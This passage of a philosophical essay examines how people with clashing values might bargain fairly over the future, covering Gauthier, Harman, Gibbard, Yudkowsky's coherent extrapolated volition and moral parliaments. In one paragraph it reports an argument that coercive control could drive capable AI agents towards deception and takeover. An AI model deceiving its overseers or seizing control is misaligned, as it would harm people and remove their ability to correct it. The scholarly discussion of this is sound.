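A strong party gets less by bargaining fairly than by using its strength. With an 80% chance of winning the race, the ecologists could get 88.9 by bargaining from their actual odds, but only 63.1 by bargaining as equals. If they know their own strength and nobody can hold them to an earlier promise, they need a reason to give up about 26 points, and their love of wild nature doesn't give them one. Ruth would need the same kind of reason if she turned out to be stronger than Owen.

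### Decency among her own values

Ruth might care about how she gets what she wants, as well as what she gets. Some antirealists separate a minimal morality from a person's larger ideals. Minimal morality is roughly the rule "don't be a jerk". It means not trampling on other people's aims to advance your own, even if those people could never reward or punish you. Ideals are what someone works for beyond that. Ruth's ideal is a future with little suffering, and Owen's is a future full of life. Minimal morality doesn't compete with either ideal, because it only limits how Ruth and Owen may pursue them.

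Carlsmith defends a similar attitude in his writing on niceness and liberal norms. Decent people are considerate towards those who want different things, and norms such as toleration and respect for boundaries let people live side by side without first agreeing on what is valuable. Even Clippy, which cares only about paperclips, would be much less frightening if it kept to these norms.

These ideas have clearer implications for ordinary life than for dividing a galaxy. Minimal morality forbids Ruth from killing Owen or locking him up. It less clearly requires her to leave him half of the stars, which neither of them owns. To reach that conclusion, she needs the further premise that taking everything tramples on other people who also have hopes for it. Many people would accept that premise, though they would disagree about how much she could take before it applied.

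The kind of value she places on fairness also matters. Suppose she treats it as one more good, worth 1,000 units on the scale that puts each inhabited star system at −102. She would then break a fair agreement to empty ten systems. With billions of systems at stake, any ordinary fixed value for fairness would be far too low. Fairness can restrain her only if she treats it as a limit on what she will do for her ideals, as many people treat promises. Such a limit doesn't have to rest on a moral fact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, Yudkowsky (2004) mentions acts that he may not commit "because I say so, that's why".

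This reason moves only people who already care about fairness. Every reason Ruth recognises, including her reason to prevent suffering, is limited in the same way, so this is hardly grounds for dropping the value. But she can't count on Owen to share it, and one-sided fairness leaves the fair side much worse off. Suppose again that the welfarists and the ecologists are equally likely to end up with the 80% odds. If the welfarists offer equal terms when they are strong but the ecologists don't do the same, the welfarists get 60.8 or 33.3, an average of 47, compared with about 59 if both sides bargain from their actual strength. So Ruth may prefer to be fair only to people who would be fair to her.

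### Terms that people could agree on

David Gauthier built a moral theory around conditional fairness in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who keep an agreement only when doing so benefits them, with constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements with anyone disposed to do the same, even if they could gain by cheating. If people can tell the two types apart reasonably well, they will make deals with constrained maximisers and exclude straightforward ones. A purely self-interested person would therefore do better to acquire a disposition that sometimes overrides self-interest.

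Gauthier also restricted where bargaining can begin. Roughly, the parties first have to give up whatever they gained by making one another worse off. If the ecologists owe their 80% chance to laboratories they stole from a rival, they can't count it as part of their starting position, though perhaps they can if they owe it to hard work. From there, two parties divide the gains as Kalai and Smorodinsky recommend.

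The restriction on the starting point does much to make the terms fair, but it is also the part a strong party has least reason to accept. A slaveholder would gain by freeing his slaves and bargaining with them only if their willing cooperation were worth more to him than what he could extract by force. Parties also have little incentive to be trustworthy in a one-time contest, because whoever wins the whole galaxy may not need partners afterwards.

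Gilbert Harman looked instead to agreements that people have already made. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (2009), he holds that all of morality consists of conventions that result from continual tacit bargaining. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, he had defended a similar thesis in 1975, that morality arises when a group comes to a tacit understanding about how its members will deal with one another. This suits an antirealist because people make conventions rather than discover them. But a morality based on conventions may not bind everyone. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman counts as plausible a form of relativism in which different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands.

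Tacit bargaining would explain why most people think it worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Anyone can be attacked, so rich and poor both gain from a rule against harming others, but a strict duty to help would cost the rich a lot and benefit them little. Lenman, reviewing Allan Gibbard's *Reconciling Our Aims*, describes Harman's suggestion that prosperous people had a disproportionate influence on moral thought and feared attack more than they feared starving for lack of charity.

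If that is right, ordinary morality is partly a power-weighted compromise. That doesn't mean we have to approve of it. Harman points out that we can use some of the principles we accept to criticise other principles, so Ruth could use a norm of fair dealing that grew out of unequal bargaining to criticise that inequality. She still has no convention to follow for dividing a galaxy, because nobody has yet had reason to make one.

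The economist Ken Binmore explains fairness norms as a solution to the problem the ecologists and welfarists faced on their curve. People who deal with one another repeatedly have many stable arrangements to choose from, and groups do better if they can settle on one without a quarrel. Binmore thinks our sense of fairness evolved because it helped people choose. At odds of 80 to 20, a norm of this kind could lead both sides to any point between (20, 96) and (44.7, 80), and neither would have reason to walk away. It couldn't lead them to (60.8, 63.1), because the ecologists would rather race. Such a norm is stable because it never leaves the strong with less than they could get by refusing a deal, but the weak might not consider it fair.

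Gibbard, an expressivist, starts from a different motive. He treats moral questions as questions of planning, including how to act, what to feel guilty about and what to resent. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) plans to live with other people, if possible, on terms that none of them could reasonably reject. He thinks a person's objection to an arrangement is unreasonable if they would have chosen that arrangement for their own good before they knew who they would be. He calls this the "You'd have agreed" retort.

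Gibbard's main example is adapted from Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two canoes capsize in rapids. A father on the bank can save either one of his own children, in the far canoe, or both children of another man, in the near one. Suppose the two fathers had discussed this beforehand, not knowing which would be on the bank. If they agree that the rescuer will save his own child, the rescuer loses nobody and the absent father loses two children, an average of one each. If they agree to save as many as possible, the rescuer loses one child and the absent father none, an average of half a child each. Both fathers would therefore choose the second agreement. The man on the bank might then keep it because the other would have done the same for him. Gibbard acknowledges that this motive might not be strong enough, and that the reason disappears if the other man would have broken his word.

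The fathers can agree because they want the same thing for themselves, but people who want different things may not. Gibbard imagines two people, Ida and Jay, and two ways of organising their society. Plan A gives Ida 9 and Jay 1, and plan B gives Ida 5 and Jay 3. Someone with an even chance of being either person would expect 5 from plan A and 4 from plan B. But suppose that 4 of Ida's 9 points under plan A come from having a big funeral, which Jay wouldn't value even if he turned out to be Ida. By his values, plan A is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average, so he would choose plan B. Each can object to the other's plan, and neither can reply that the other would have agreed to it. Gibbard concludes that people can't simply infer a person's good from that person's preferences, and that forming a conception of it is part of working out how to live together.

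Ruth and Owen have this problem in a severe form. If Ruth forgets who she is but still cares about suffering as she does now, she will choose an empty galaxy, whoever she turns out to be. Owen will choose a full one. To agree, they would have to set aside their values as well as their identities, and ask how well each arrangement would satisfy whatever values they turned out to have. Gibbard follows the economist John Harsanyi in arguing that people in this position would maximise total satisfaction. For the ecologists and welfarists, if we assume that complete victory is equally good for either side, that means W = 50 and E = 75, which is worse for the welfarists than a Nash bargain between equals. Lenman doubts that Harsanyi's version of the choice is fair, because people in that position would prefer a world where one person has loads of fun and another has none to a world where both have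 plenty, as long as the total was a little higher.

Gibbard goes on to argue that people should adopt common goals and not merely limit how they pursue separate ones. When each person pursues their own goals, the outcome can be one that everyone thinks is worse than what they could have achieved together. Lenman replies with Troilus and Diomedes, who are both courting Cressida. A demon gives each man a choice of buttons. One button is better for him whatever his rival does, but if both men choose that way, each has a lower chance of winning her than the one in three he could have had by cooperating. Lenman suggests that such a remote possibility is no reason for the rivals to give up their separate hopes. They can compete, as long as neither abducts Cressida or murders the other. The possibility isn't remote for Ruth and Owen, since an arms race has the same structure, but they could escape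 it by signing a treaty without coming to share a goal.

None of this gives a strong party a reason to care whether others could accept its terms. Gibbard says that nothing in his metaethics settles the matter, and he addresses people who already share the aim or might come to share it. A recent proposal for AI has the same gap. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends that AI systems approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach, partly to prevent one party from imposing its view on the rest. But it defines a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off, in expectation, than their best outside option. If Owen can expect to lose everything without a deal, one that gives him a single star meets that standard for him.

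### Advice for an opponent

If someone with Owen's values were about to take control of the future and asked Ruth what to do, telling him to adopt her values would be no use. She would need a rule he might follow while still thinking as he does, but that would give some weight to people like her. If she can find one, perhaps she should follow it herself when she is in control.

Yudkowsky uses this argument to choose a goal for a superintelligence. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are clever, cautious and afraid of ruining the future. He would advise them to work out what they would want if they were wiser, rather than trust their present opinions. They would give him the same advice, and would want him to consult the wishes of the whole world, since they couldn't get him to consult only Muslims. He therefore tries to follow the advice himself.

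The result is a procedure called coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. A superintelligence would make corrections of this kind for everyone alive. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

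Unlike a majority vote, the procedure takes into account how strong and settled a wish is, so one held firmly by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60%. In Yudkowsky's original sketch, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. Where people's improved wishes diverge, the AI leaves their options open. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The procedure is only a starting point, since people's improved wishes could include replacing it with something quite different.

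Ruth and Owen would presumably agree that nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips, and they might agree on designing minds that suffer less. But if ethics has as many free parameters as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, Ruth and Owen would probably disagree about how many star systems to settle. Yudkowsky's procedure would then leave that question open, and they would still have to bargain over it.

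Yudkowsky gives several reasons for consulting everybody. He thinks programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If they took one, other people would have a motive to fight over the program. The programmers might also be making deep mistakes without knowing it, as past generations did about slavery, and consulting more people gives them a chance to correct those mistakes. Critics ask about "Dennis", who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky replies by removing the adviser's own name from any advice. Anyone other than Dennis, however selfish, would then tell the programmers to ignore demands like his.

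This should appeal to someone who fears being badly wrong by her own standards, or who dislikes making an exception of herself. It has much less appeal for a confident person who already has power. Ruth's restraint wouldn't cause an opponent to show restraint, and once she controlled the future, she would have nobody left to advise.

Even if Ruth accepts the argument, she has to decide who counts as "everybody". A comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests giving equal weight to every living person, to every creature whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate, or to all humans who have ever lived. It also suggests counting the people who would have existed in future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds aliens and whatever intelligent species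 might have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived. Removing names from the rules doesn't help Ruth choose among them, because none of them contains a name.

The commenter also notices a tension between Yudkowsky's reasons. If the point is to prevent a fight, the natural rule would give each person enough influence that they had nothing to gain by fighting. Equal weights would deprive researchers, investors and regulators of most of their influence, and they are well placed to resist. Arbital's answer is that living people are an obvious group to choose, a "Schelling point" that people can converge on because each expects the others to. The commenter doubts that any of the groups is obvious enough to end the argument. A rule that is easy to converge on may still be unfair to those it leaves out.

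Equal standing can also reward people who want to do harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in bargains that start from the "random dictator" point, where each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Everyone else would value that lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do slightly better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no hell. Ruth would be in this position because she gives suffering a weight of 100.

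### Disagreement as a reason to compromise

The arguments so far leave Ruth's values as they are and limit what she does about them. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, thinks that disagreement can also change the balance of reasons itself. He is replying to Simon May, who accepts that people often have practical reasons to compromise over policy, such as keeping the peace, but denies that disagreement gives them any further, principled reason. Suppose Jane has reached a pro-choice view on abortion after giving due weight to everything relevant, including respect for her opponents. May thinks their continued disagreement shouldn't move her to a middle position. It might remind her that she is fallible, but she could be just as wrong about the compromise.

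Kappel agrees that lower confidence doesn't by itself favour the middle. In his example, Adele and Betty are equally thoughtful and know all of each other's arguments. Adele thinks an early fetus has no independent moral standing, and Betty thinks it has the same standing as an adult. After reflecting on their disagreement, each drops from 90% to 60% confidence in her own view, so each still thinks her own view is the most likely. But Kappel proposes a "Reduced Weight Principle", under which people who become less confident of a moral commitment should give less weight to the considerations it identifies. The commitments that Adele and Betty share, such as respect, inclusion and reciprocity, then count for relatively more.

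Kappel doesn't specify how much weight to remove. In the simplest version, a view's weight would be proportional to the person's confidence in it. Suppose Adele's view of the fetus would give her policy 10 points if she were certain of it, and the shared commitments give a compromise 7 points. Her policy wins by 9 to 7 if she is 90% confident, but the compromise wins by 7 to 6 if she is only 60% confident.

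Compromising in this way looks a lot like changing one's mind. Kappel admits that the line between compromise and correction isn't sharp, but Adele still holds her original view and can hope to convince Betty of it. His account also involves no bargaining, since Adele can adjust her weights without asking Betty for anything. Kappel considers this an advantage because it separates a principled reason to compromise from a political deal.

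Ruth can't use the argument as it stands. Adele becomes less confident because she and Betty can't both be right, whereas Ruth doesn't think Owen is wrong. She might still be unsure what her idealised values are. If she and her brother are alike in temperament and have thought about suffering for equally long, his conclusions are some evidence of where she might end up. That gives her a reason to be a little less sure of her weight of 100, but not to compromise with Clippy. It makes fair dealing more attractive only if she already gives some weight to respect and reciprocity.

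### Those who cannot bargain

Animals and people who don't exist yet can't agree to anything, and perhaps some digital minds can't either. Their inability to agree is a worse problem for theories based on agreement than the reluctance of the strong. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality that rests on mutual benefit.

Animals can still have advocates. Arbital's account suggests that a vegan needn't seize control of the extrapolation to protect them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The account gives three reasons for not consulting the animals themselves. First, including them could be a mistake, and if it isn't, our improved wishes will correct the omission. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things. Third, people who don't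 care about animals might think it unfair to include them, so those who do care should spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

According to the same account, the first two reasons would equally justify the programmers in consulting only themselves. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third reason, and on the fact that mammals can't sponsor the project or get angry about it. Neither can the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who is the account's example. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't protest effectively either, but the account includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems more like something a jerk would do, and partly because their relatives might take offence. It is uncomfortable that a baby's standing depends even slightly on its relatives.

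Under this arrangement, whatever the animals get comes out of their sympathisers' share, whereas it would come out of everyone's if animals had standing of their own. The ecologists' curve roughly illustrates the difference. With a starting point of (0, 0) and equal weights, Nash's rule gives the welfarists 57.7 and the ecologists 66.7. If a trustee for the animals is added, with the same weight as each of the other parties and the same aims as the welfarists, the rule maximises W × W × E, which gives the welfarists 70.7 and the ecologists 50.

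Giving the animals their own standing would also protect them if the welfarists lost influence. Suppose the ecologists outweigh the welfarists by four to one. Without a trustee, the welfarists' score falls to 33.3. If the trustee keeps a third of the total weight and the two human parties divide the rest four to one, their score falls only to about 55.

Somebody still has to decide what the trustee should ask for. An ecologist might say that a deer would choose a hard life in the forest over no life at all, while a welfarist might think this is true of hardly any insects. Tomasik points out that extrapolation seems to require beings who can reason about ethics and consider arguments, which rules out many animals that have emotions and implicit desires. Trustees for these animals would be guessing, probably in line with their own values.

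Future people raise a further difficulty because the parties to the bargain decide which people will exist. If every future person counts, Owen can strengthen his case by planning a galaxy crowded with people who will be glad to live there. Ruth would leave the galaxy empty, so the beings she would rather not create get no vote. The ecologists gained 13 points just by splitting into two factions, whereas Owen would be adding billions of new supporters. Counting only people who will exist whatever the parties decide would prevent this, but it would leave out almost everyone the decision affects.

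Under minimal morality, future people might have grounds for complaint against whoever created them, which is more modest than a share of the votes. It seems wrong, for example, to create a mind that will regret having been born, or to give it a much worse life than one could easily have provided. Ruth and Owen might both accept such rules, though the rules wouldn't settle how many minds to create.

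Some digital minds might be able to bargain very well. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes three ways the values of AI systems could come to match ours. People could force their values on the systems, the systems could discover the same moral values for themselves, or they could have rational grounds for accepting a social contract that benefits both sides. Sekatskaya favours the contract because she expects forced control to drive capable AI agents towards deception and eventually a takeover. This argument gives us a reason to make terms with a digital mind that could cause trouble, but no reason to be kind to one that can suffer and can't resist.

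Yudkowsky worried about such minds in 2004. If 80% of humanity remained selfish however far an AI extrapolated their wishes, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not hurt the selfish majority. He declined to build in a bill of rights because he thought fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. At most he would allow a "Last Judge", someone who could look at the result and switch the AI off.

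In Arbital's later version, the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors can veto the result. If they do, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. Anyone who complains about this exclusion is defending a readiness to act unilaterally, so they have no good objection when the contributors do the same. The tortured minds would still depend on sympathisers, who would now have to be among the people who built the AI.

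Largely for this reason, Tomasik hesitates to regard a power-weighted compromise as morality. He also expects ordinary egoism to strongly influence any such compromise, because most human motives aren't moral. He is content with such a compromise as a strategy. One lesson of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, was not to envy what other players got. But if Ruth made the compromise her standard of right and wrong, she could no longer say that the animals had received too little. Tomasik similarly thinks Yudkowsky's proposal is an admirable goal, because people can agree on it instead of fighting, but he isn't sure it is what he actually wants.

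### Judging between values with another value

Fairness is one of Ruth's non-universal values, like her hatred of suffering, so it may seem odd for her to use it to settle disputes between values. Yudkowsky faces the same difficulty. A libertarian questioner objects that a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce people, and insists that libertarians don't impose their views on others. Yudkowsky replies that building libertarian rules into the AI would impose libertarianism on humankind. But he accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a procedure that permits coercion.

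Unlike most values, fairness concerns how to treat people who want different things, so people with opposite aims can share it. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to find out. The comparison only partly fits, because if Ruth is right about ethics, no fair procedure will reveal the correct number of inhabited stars. She and Owen would accept a procedure because both care about fairness, or because both expect to benefit from the procedure.

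If Ruth and Owen both care about fairness, they can rule out some rules by asking whether they would still call them fair if they swapped values. An ecologist who wants bargaining to start from "doing nothing" should consider a world from which people had long ago removed all the wild animals. Doing nothing would probably no longer seem a neutral default to him, so he ought to give it up. The test can't settle whether to use an even chance of total victory or the anti-utopia point, since either rule looks the same after the swap. Ruth and Owen could therefore agree that they owe each other fair terms and still disagree about which terms are fair.

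If Owen doesn't care about fairness, Ruth can't show him he has made a mistake. She can still be fair to him, as she might keep a promise to a liar, but she will have to decide how much of the galaxy she would give up to do so. Being fair wouldn't require her to approve of the result. Yudkowsky says his procedure would have no moral authority, and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions if it went against them. Ruth could likewise keep to a fair settlement while thinking it allowed far too much suffering and still trying to change Owen's mind.

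## Moral parliaments for people who deny moral truth

Unlike Ruth and Owen, their cousin Hana doesn't know what she wants. On some days she agrees with Ruth about suffering and on others with Owen, and she is also drawn to an older morality of promises and family duties. Some philosophers think that a person like Hana should decide as if her views were parties negotiating with each other. This idea makes most sense if one of the views is true and Hana doesn't know which, so an antirealist who wants to use it has to interpret it differently.

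### Choosing when theories disagree

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She can have a pork pie, linguine with clams or a lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence, or degree of belief, among four views. She gives 40% to the view that only human welfare matters, which permits only the pie. She gives 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. She gives the remaining 20% to a rule that forbids eating pork but permits both the linguine and the curry.

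If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she will order the pie, though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will order the linguine, which she thinks has a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. On the humans-only view, eating the curry would mean a little less pleasure, while on other views eating the pie is seriously wrong.

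The leading method that does consider the stakes is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Kira scores each option by how choiceworthy it is according to each theory, then averages the scores, weighting each by her credence in the theory. She would probably choose the curry by this method. She would be treating moral doubt as a sensible person treats doubt about the weather when deciding whether to take an umbrella. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the fullest defence of the method in *Moral Uncertainty*.

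It has two well-known difficulties. Kira needs a common scale for the theories' scores, but nobody has found a generally accepted way to compare the wrongness of breaking an absolute rule with a loss of welfare. The method also seems fanatical, because a theory she finds almost impossible to believe can determine her decisions if it assigns them enormous stakes. If she has even the slightest credence that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, she may have to organise her life around protecting insects.

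### How the parliament works

Nick Bostrom proposed a different method in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, for example one seat per percentage point. The delegates negotiate before they vote. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise.

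Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under this rule a party with 60 of the 100 seats still has a 40% chance of losing, so it has a reason to make concessions to the others. But a lottery could select something that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that there will be a lottery, and then the option with the most votes wins. They expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, which none of the delegates strongly opposes.

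Suppose Hana gives 40 seats to Ruth's view, 35 to Owen's and 25 to a view that puts duties first. She has to decide whether to give her savings to a space-settlement programme or to a campaign against settlement, and whether to sell her late father's farm or keep it, as she promised him she would. The delegates for Ruth's and Owen's views score 10 for getting their way on the savings and 1 for getting their way on the farm, which both would sell to raise more money. The duty delegates score 10 for keeping the farm and 1 for giving the savings to settlement.

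With no deals, settlement gets 60 votes and selling the farm gets 75. The delegates for Ruth's view expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75 from the lotteries. They can do better by trading with the duty delegates, who will vote for the campaign in return for votes to keep the farm. The campaign and keeping the farm then get 65 votes each.

That leaves Owen's side much worse off, so his delegates propose a settlement programme restricted to minds designed to suffer very little. Suppose Ruth's and Owen's delegates both rate this at 8, and the duty delegates like it as much as any other settlement. If everyone votes for it and for keeping the farm, all three parties do better than under either earlier arrangement.

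| Expected score | No deals | Vote trade | New option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's view (40 seats) | 4.75 | 6.85 | 8 |
| Owen's view (35 seats) | 6.75 | 3.85 | 8 |
| Duties first (25 seats) | 3.1 | 6.85 | 11 |

The scores in different rows have no common unit, so the 11 doesn't mean that the duty view did best. Hana never had to decide how many galaxies full of happy lives would outweigh a broken promise.

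Newberry and Ord also think the parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises, and a simple case supports this. Suppose Hana has 70% credence in one theory and 30% in another. Each theory rates its own favourite option at 100, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 55. If a point is worth the same on both scales, the first theory's favourite has an expected choiceworthiness of 70 and beats the compromise, which has 55. In the parliament, the first theory has 70 delegates and the second has 30. They could agree that 30 delegates from each side will vote for the compromise, while the first theory's other 40 vote for its favourite. The larger party would then expect 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 100 = 73 from the lottery instead of 70, and the smaller party would expect 33 instead of 30, so both would accept. The compromise then wins by 60 votes to 40.

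The larger party gets 55, but it could have had 100 if it had known that the option with the most votes would win. The compromise depends on the delegates' false belief about the voting rule. This may not trouble Hana, since she can stipulate what her imaginary delegates believe.

A more serious problem is that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats. One ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can also choose a series of actions that every theory ranks below some other series. Putting every decision of Hana's life into one negotiation would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common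 sense about when to convene the parliament.

### A formula instead of a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate and the vote with the weighted Nash solution, using Hana's credences as the weights. Maximising the weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains, whereas expected choiceworthiness averages the scores themselves. Logarithms rise more slowly as gains grow, so an extra point adds more to the Nash average when it goes to a theory that has gained little. The Nash solution therefore tends to favour options that are tolerable under every theory, and it needs no common scale for comparing the theories' scores.

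Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test bargaining on James, who is dividing a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare. Suppose he has 60% credence in a theory that favours poverty relief and 40% in one that favours animals, and that each theory's score rises linearly with the money its cause receives. If bargaining starts from the worst outcome for each theory, the Nash version gives 60% of the money to poverty and 40% to animals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to one cause unless the two tie. Many people in James's position want to split the money, so this seems to favour bargaining.

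But under the Nash version, James could just as well toss a weighted coin and give everything to poverty with a probability of 60%, because each theory's expected score is the same for the coin as for the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as content with the coin. If they are right, the formula supports splitting for a reason that donors don't share.

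The result also depends heavily on the disagreement point, and some disagreement points bring fanaticism back. Suppose Hana has 99% credence in Owen's view and 1% in a view that puts insects first, and each view rates its own project at 1 and the other's at 0. If disagreement would give both views 0, the insect project gets a 1% share. If disagreement would give Owen's view −200 and the insect view 0, the insect project gets everything, because Owen's delegates fear a breakdown so much that they hardly care which project wins. The formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that this happens whenever disagreement would give Owen's view less than −99.

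How Hana groups her decisions matters too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours work on extinction, while common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. The scores for utilitarianism and common sense, in that order, are:

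| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as one decision, the Nash version recommends letting the two die and funding the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats them separately, it recommends tossing a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on each theory, and she has a one-in-four chance of both killing somebody and neglecting extinction, which is very bad on both theories. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same advice either way, as long as the two issues are separable on both theories.

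Mainly because of the coin and the grouping problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, which puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. They think the most promising argument for bargaining is that its Nash version resists fanaticism somewhat better, though they aren't sure that fanaticism is a fault.

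### The case for the marketplace

Plant is more favourable to a version of bargaining in which each theory can spend its share of your money and time or trade with it. Suppose you have a 10% credence that you ought to give most of what you own to the poor. Maximising expected choiceworthiness may lead you to give nearly all of it, because so many lives are at stake according to that theory. In Plant's marketplace, the demanding theory gives away its tenth, the others give a little of theirs, and you donate somewhat more than 10%.

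Some decisions are harder to divide. Suppose you have 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is fine. Splitting a meal in those proportions would satisfy neither side. The permissive theory's representatives could use their larger share to insist on meat, but Plant thinks they would usually give way and ask for something later, perhaps more time for charity work, because they will need the other side's cooperation again.

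Plant also argues that moral and factual uncertainty differ in a way that counts against fanaticism. It seems reasonable to choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over the certainty of saving one. If a religion you are almost sure is false teaches that converting somebody is worth a billion lives, it seems much less reasonable to convert them for that reason. You are certain to get the conversion, but you think it is almost certainly worthless.

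Plant's reply to the grouping problem is that planning a life is complicated even for people who have no moral doubts. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Jenny should toss coins under bargaining when she wouldn't under expected choiceworthiness. Plant also leaves open how bargaining could account for the value of studying ethics. A delegate who is certain of a theory will support further study only if it is likely to win that theory more seats. Even so, Plant tentatively ranks bargaining above expected choiceworthiness, because it avoids fanaticism, needs no common scale and explains why people split their donations.

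*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) shows why dividing resources by credence isn't enough without bargaining. In its example, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another as the water rises, and there are only enough bricks to block one shaft. One theory values all the animals equally, and another values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both theories, while blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second. If you do nothing, six giraffes and twelve canaries will survive, which the paper scores at about 16 and 8. Giving each theory half of the bricks would leave both shafts half-blocked, which kills all the animals. Two people who held these theories would talk to each other first. If they used Nash's rule with that disaster as the disagreement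 point, they would leave both shafts alone, since 16 × 8 = 128 and blocking either shaft gives a product of 100.

The choice between bargaining and expected choiceworthiness therefore depends a good deal on how bad one thinks fanaticism is. An antirealist may also prefer bargaining because it doesn't require a common scale for comparing value across theories. But both methods start from credences in moral theories, which she may not have.

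### What could a credence be?

Hana can be 40% sure that it will rain tomorrow because it will either rain or not. If she becomes an error theorist, she will think that no moral theory is true. If her credence in a theory is how strongly she believes it is true, she will then give every theory 0%, and her moral parliament will have no members.

Sepielli accepts moral uncertainty, but in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about the approach. Expressivists, who think that moral judgements are attitudes, can't simply say that Hana half-believes a moral fact. Yet people feel more sure that torture is wrong than that eating eggs is, and MacAskill and colleagues report in *Metaethical Implications* that today's leading noncognitivists agree they need to account for degrees of moral certainty.

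The problem may extend beyond antirealists. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that hardly anyone can be both morally uncertain and confident that realism is true. His reason is that morally uncertain people have only a vague grasp of the moral reality that realists believe in, so they should wonder whether it exists.

A realist could answer that some moral truths, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent children, are self-evident, and that there may be others that are not. Gloor replies that a few truths that nearly everyone accepts are no evidence of a moral reality extensive enough to settle what wellbeing is or whether we should create more happy people. Ruth and Owen disagree about both questions. Moral facts that we could never discover would make no practical difference, and Gloor doubts that the idea of such facts makes sense.

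Alternatively, the realist could compare herself to someone who sees a large grey animal behind a bush and can't tell whether it is a hippo or a rhino, but knows that something is there. She could also point to early chemists, who were right that there was something to study. Gloor thinks these comparisons fail because chemistry and mathematics have agreed methods for settling what counts as knowledge, and moral philosophy doesn't. The realist's vague impression of moral truth may not correspond to anything definite.

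This argument is stronger against someone who expects realism to answer the contested questions than against a realist who claims only that those questions have answers. We can be confident that life on Earth began somehow without knowing how, though biology gives us independent reasons to expect an answer there. Gloor accepts that evidence of convergence among careful thinkers could supply such reasons in ethics, but doesn't expect to find it. When a commenter objected that moral uncertainty doesn't presuppose realism, Gloor agreed and explained that the target was confident realism. If the argument is right, most people who use a moral parliament should suspect that some of their credences are not probabilities of moral truth. Like Hana, they need to know what else those numbers could be.

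### Four ways to fill the seats

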